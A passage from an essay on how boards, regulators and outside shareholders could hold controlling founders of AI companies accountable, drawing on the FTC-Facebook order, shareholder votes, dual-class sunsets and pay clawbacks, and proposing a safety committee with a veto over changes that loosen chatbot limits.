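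Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, argued that the rules in the FTC's settlement with Facebook mostly produced paperwork, as if regulators had told carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. The privacy committee had no veto over management, and Zuckerberg could in effect choose the people who chose its members. Chopra called the personal certifications "laudable, but limited." Zuckerberg certifies that Facebook followed its own procedures, whereas an executive who certifies financial reports vouches that they meet an accounting standard.

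The settlement also released Facebook's officers and directors from claims that they had breached the earlier order. Chopra complained that the majority had justified this without citing a deposition of Zuckerberg or any other executive. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. The order therefore made Zuckerberg answer for future compliance without requiring him to explain past conduct. A lawsuit might have forced him to explain it, but could also have taken years and produced no committee.

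In 2023, the FTC accused Meta of breaking the order and proposed tighter restrictions, including a ban on selling information about minors for targeted advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). The FTC alleged that Facebook had misled users about a feature that was supposed to cut off apps they had stopped using. It also alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids had let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents hadn't approved.

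These allegations are a poor test of the committee. It got its first members in May 2020, but the Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019 and the app feature dates from 2018. Better evidence is the FTC's 2023 statement that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. If so, the assessor was doing its job, but the company still hadn't fixed the program.

The order remains in force until at least 2040, but the attempt to strengthen it has been slow. In January 2025, the commission rejected Meta's arguments against reopening the case (Ferguson, *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). An appeals court revived Meta's challenge that May. In April 2026, the government was still asking a judge to deny Meta's renewed motion to stop the proceedings (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). The commission has spent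 more than three years trying to amend its own order, which is too slow to supervise prompts that change overnight.

The committee's job has grown to include AI. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) makes it responsible for overseeing product compliance, including young users' well-being and the development of AI. The committee can investigate anything within its remit, with full access to the company's records and staff, and hire its own lawyers and experts at Meta's expense. But the charter doesn't require managers to show the committee a new chatbot rule before it takes effect.

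Fifteen months after this charter took effect, a leak revealed that Meta's rules let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The approvals Reuters reported came from Meta's staff, not from the committee, whose members may not have known about the rules. They could have asked, but directors rarely request documents they don't know exist.

Business Insider listed three directors, Peggy Alford, Nancy Killefer and Robert Kimmitt, as the committee's first members, and Meta lists the same three now. Zuckerberg has evidently not purged the committee, which may mean that the protections work or that its members have never seriously inconvenienced him.

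### A safety committee with a veto

An AI company could give a committee the veto that Facebook's committee lacks. The veto would cover a defined list of changes, such as releasing a new model, weakening a safeguard for minors, or telling a model to answer requests it used to refuse. OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, but there is no public record that it has.

Medical research has much more experience with vetoes. Under American federal rules, an ethics board must approve most government-funded studies of human subjects before they begin, and any later changes before they are made. A university's president may cancel a study that the board has approved, but may not approve one that it has rejected. The board's weakness is that the university appoints its members. Researchers have often found these boards slow and inconsistent, and know much less about how well they protect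 people.

A founder facing such a veto would probably look for ways around the list of changes it covers. If the list covered only "major" changes, staff could make twenty minor ones instead. The instruction that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims was a single line, so it would look minor if judged by length. The list should therefore be based on what a change permits the model to do, and an auditor should check a sample of the changes that staff classed as minor. A founder could also leave the veto intact and cut the committee's staff, so the committee needs a budget that management does not set.

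### Directors whom outside shareholders elect

A committee's members will be more independent if the founder's votes don't elect them. In Israel, many listed companies have a controlling shareholder, and the 1999 companies law has required such companies to have at least two "external directors". Electing an external director generally requires a majority of the votes cast by shareholders other than the controller. External directors serve for three years, and the controller cannot dismiss them for asking difficult questions.

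The best evidence that such votes can restrain a controller comes from a related 2011 reform in Israel, which let outside shareholders veto the pay of controllers and their relatives who work as executives. *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (Fried, Kamar and Yafeh, 2020) found that these executives' pay fell, and that some quit or worked for nothing when shareholders would probably have rejected their pay. This shows that controllers respond to a vote they can't win, but not that outside shareholders would use one to protect a chatbot's users.

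Britain adopted a weaker rule in 2014. At many companies with a controlling shareholder, independent directors had to win two votes, one of all shareholders and one of outside shareholders only. But if a candidate lost the outside vote, the company could wait 90 days and hold another vote in which the controller's shares counted, so the controller could still get its candidate elected.

Even without a loophole, a founder can keep outside directors outnumbered or poorly informed. Two outside directors on a board of eight can't block anything by themselves, but they can record objections in the minutes, which a court may later read. A founder can also befriend directors or do business with them. Meta's settlement with its shareholders is meant to limit such ties. *Exhibit A Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) requires the company's chief legal officer to screen certain proposed relationships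 before they begin and the lead independent director to assess any potential conflict.

### What outside shareholders voted for in 2026

Recent votes show what outside shareholders would do with more power. The table gives support for seven proposals that failed at the 2026 annual meetings of Meta and Alphabet. The last column shows support without the ten-vote shares, which insiders mostly hold, assuming that all of those shares voted against. The Meta figures come from the vote counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the Alphabet figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company.

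| Proposal | Company | Support, all votes | Support without ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for every share | Meta | 26% | 85% |
| Report on oversight of data used in AI | Meta | 10% | 33% |
| Data protection assessment of chatbots | Meta | 7% | 21% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | Meta | 3% | 11% |
| One vote for every share | Alphabet | 31% | 96% |
| Report on oversight of data used in AI | Alphabet | 12% | 38% |
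| Make the audit committee oversee AI | Alphabet | 4% | 12% |

The estimates in the last column are too high if some holders of ten-vote shares did not vote or voted for a proposal. Even so, outside shareholders clearly want equal votes, and most of them rejected every AI proposal in the table. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, puts average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 7.6 percent in 2026, down from 21.4 percent in 2024.

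Shareholders who vote against a proposal may still support safety. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. Alphabet's board had also created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, which gave shareholders a reason to think the audit committee didn't need the added responsibility.

In Meta's director elections, on the same assumption about ten-vote shares, only about 44 percent of the other votes supported John Elkann, who won easily once Zuckerberg's votes were counted. But about 79 percent of the other votes supported Zuckerberg. Directors elected by these shareholders might oppose him on pay or conflicts of interest, but they would probably not be eager to remove him.

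A shareholder proposal can influence a company without passing. In 2018, more than 45 percent of Facebook's independent shareholders supported a proposal for a risk oversight committee, which the company opposed. Two weeks after the vote, the board adopted most of the idea, according to Open MIC's *Following pressure from shareholders, Facebook board adopts new focus on privacy*. But the board decided what to adopt, and could have ignored the vote.

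### Extra votes that expire

A sunset clause removes the founder's voting advantage. When Groupon, the discount voucher company, went public in 2011, its founders held shares with 150 votes each. Five years later, its charter converted all shares into a single class with one vote each. Investor groups usually ask for a slightly longer period. For example, the Council of Institutional Investors recommends phasing out dual-class shares over seven years, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

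Facebook went public in May 2012. A seven-year sunset would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes two months before the FTC announced its settlement, and the board could then have considered his future without his consent.

In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the SEC, compared 157 companies that had gone public with dual-class shares. Seven years or more after listing, investors valued companies with permanent dual-class shares significantly less than those with sunset clauses. The clauses may not have caused the difference, since founders who agree to them may already run better companies. The comparison also did not measure whether anyone was held accountable for harming users.

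A sunset can also depend on the founder's conduct. Since 2018, Hong Kong's stock exchange has required new dual-class companies to end a founder's extra votes if the founder dies, leaves the board, or is judged by the exchange to be no longer fit to be a director, for example after a conviction for fraud. The last condition matters most here because someone outside the company decides whether it applies. The exchange seems not to have used it in any prominent case, so its effect is hard to judge.

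Founders have several ways around a sunset. They can ask shareholders to extend it and vote their own high-vote shares in favor, unless the charter excludes those shares. They can also move the AI business into a private company that they control. If the sunset depends on a proven breach, a founder has a strong reason to settle before one is proven. When Facebook settled with the FTC, it neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the settlement would not have triggered a clause that required an admission or a court's finding.

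A sunset on a fixed date is harder for a founder to avoid, but it applies regardless of what the founder has done. A reckless founder would keep the votes until the seven years were over, and a careful one would lose them at that point too. SpaceX's charter contains what Bebchuk and Kastiel call "an ironclad commitment" to Musk. Even with a seven-year sunset, that commitment would have lasted until 2033.

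### Taking back pay

Wells Fargo, an American bank without a controlling shareholder, shows what a board can do when it is free to act. Over about five years, the bank dismissed some 5,300 employees, many of them junior, for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. After the scandal became public in 2016, the directors took back or canceled about $69 million of pay from the chief executive, John Stumpf, who left that October. They acted because customers had been harmed, without waiting for the bank to restate its financial results.

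The law rarely requires companies to recover executives' pay. Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have made listed companies recover bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, even if the executives did nothing wrong. But no rule requires a company to recover a bonus because its chatbot insulted people. A board would need its own policy to do that, and outside shareholders have shown little interest in one. At Meta, a proposal for just a report on linking pay to child safety won only about 11 percent of the votes outside the shares that carry ten votes each.

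Research on policies for recovering pay after accounting errors is somewhat encouraging. In 2012, Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies corrected their accounts less often after voluntarily adopting such policies. In 2015, they found that these companies also switched to methods of improving profits that were not covered by the policies, much as companies did after Sarbanes-Oxley.

A board can recover little pay from a founder who takes little. Zuckerberg takes a one-dollar salary, and his wealth comes from shares he has owned for years. Musk has more to lose, because he can still forfeit his restricted SpaceX shares, about a tenth of the company, if SpaceX misses its targets. SpaceX could have added a condition that he forfeits some of them if he orders staff to bypass a safety review, and future grants could include one.

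The next table applies the four questions to the real examples.

| Example | Who appoints | Who can remove | What they must be told | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's privacy committee | The board, on a nominating committee's advice | Two-thirds of votes during a term; Zuckerberg at the annual election | Privacy risks and the assessor's findings, quarterly | Choice of assessor and compliance officers, but no product |
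| Research ethics board | The institution | The institution | Each study and change, in advance | The study or change |
| Israeli external directors | Shareholders, with outside support | Shareholders or a court, on limited grounds | What other directors are told | Little by themselves |
| Hong Kong's loss of extra votes | The exchange decides, not the company | Not the founder | Events such as convictions | The founder's extra votes |
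| Wells Fargo's pay recovery | All shareholders elect the board | All shareholders | Results of the board's own inquiry | Pay, after the harm |

### The invented case with stronger rules

None of these would be enough alone, but their strengths could be combined. Suppose that a regulator had imposed the following terms on the invented company after an earlier failure:

- Outside shareholders alone elect three directors, who serve for three years and make up the safety committee. Only a court can remove them early.
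- A safety officer, whom only the committee can dismiss, must approve any change that loosens the chatbot's limits.
- The committee receives the decision record within a day of a serious failure and can question anyone at the company.
- The committee can cancel shares the founder hasn't yet earned. If a court finds that the founder deliberately bypassed the safety officer, the founder's high-vote shares become ordinary ones.

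At 12:05 a.m., the founder phones the manager and asks to have the limits removed. At 1:40, the engineer tries to publish the new line, but the software blocks it because nobody has approved it. The manager calls the safety officer, who asks for test results, but there are none. To get the change that night, the founder has to justify it to someone who can refuse and whom the founder can't fire, which would usually end the matter.

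Suppose instead that the founder tells the manager to publish from an old account that the block doesn't cover. By morning the chatbot has done the same harm as in the original case. The committee gets the record that day and calls in the engineer, the manager and the founder. The founder now has to answer in Bovens's full sense, because the three directors can ask questions, reach a judgment and cancel the shares. The founder could stay away, as Musk did from his interview in Paris, but the committee could decide without hearing from the founder.

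The committee could also ask the court to end the founder's extra votes. If the court agreed, the founder would answer to the whole board. The board could dismiss the founder as chief executive, and the founder would no longer have the votes to replace the directors.

The plan could still fail if the founder and the manager both denied the call. The committee would have to decide whom to believe based on the engineer's account, a phone record and the manager's denial. It might decide wrongly, but the founder would at least have had to explain what happened to people who were free to doubt the explanation.

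### Urgent fixes and profit-minded investors

Requiring approval could delay an urgent safety fix. OpenAI's staff changed GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce its flattery, and waiting for three directors to meet would have left users with the more flattering version for longer. The approval rule should therefore apply only to changes that loosen a model's limits. Staff could immediately restore an earlier version or add a restriction, then explain the change the next day. American rules on medical research similarly let researchers change a study without approval to remove an immediate danger to participants.

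It won't always be obvious whether a change makes a model safer. A line that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide may prevent it from giving bad advice, or from telling someone where to get help. A founder could also describe a looser prompt as a fix, and might sincerely believe it. Four days before Grok praised Hitler, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The safety officer should therefore classify each change by its text and test results, and the committee should review emergency changes within a few days.

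The objection that investors may also put money ahead of safety is harder to answer. Lévesque finds that AI companies already favor money when it conflicts with their mission, and the votes at Meta and Alphabet give little reason to expect outside shareholders to act differently. Giving them control could replace a founder who ignores safety with investors who find it expensive. It could also remove a founder who was holding back a dangerous model.

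A veto is fairly safe because it lets directors block a change but not order one. Directors who wanted to release a risky model could not use it to overrule a cautious founder. Pay recovery is also fairly safe if it applies only when someone has bypassed a review. A sunset with a fixed date is the riskiest of these powers, because it eventually gives every decision to whoever owns most of the shares. For an AI company, a sunset triggered by a serious breach is better, though harder to enforce.

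Outside shareholders might still elect directors who approve anything profitable. Requiring a regulator to approve the candidates, as the FTC approves Facebook's assessor, could reduce this risk. But the directors would owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders. The Facebook order expressly left those duties unchanged, and Chopra objected that the committee's members would owe theirs to shareholders rather than users. A law that creates a safety committee should therefore require its members to weigh harm to people who own no shares, and protect them from shareholder lawsuits for doing so.
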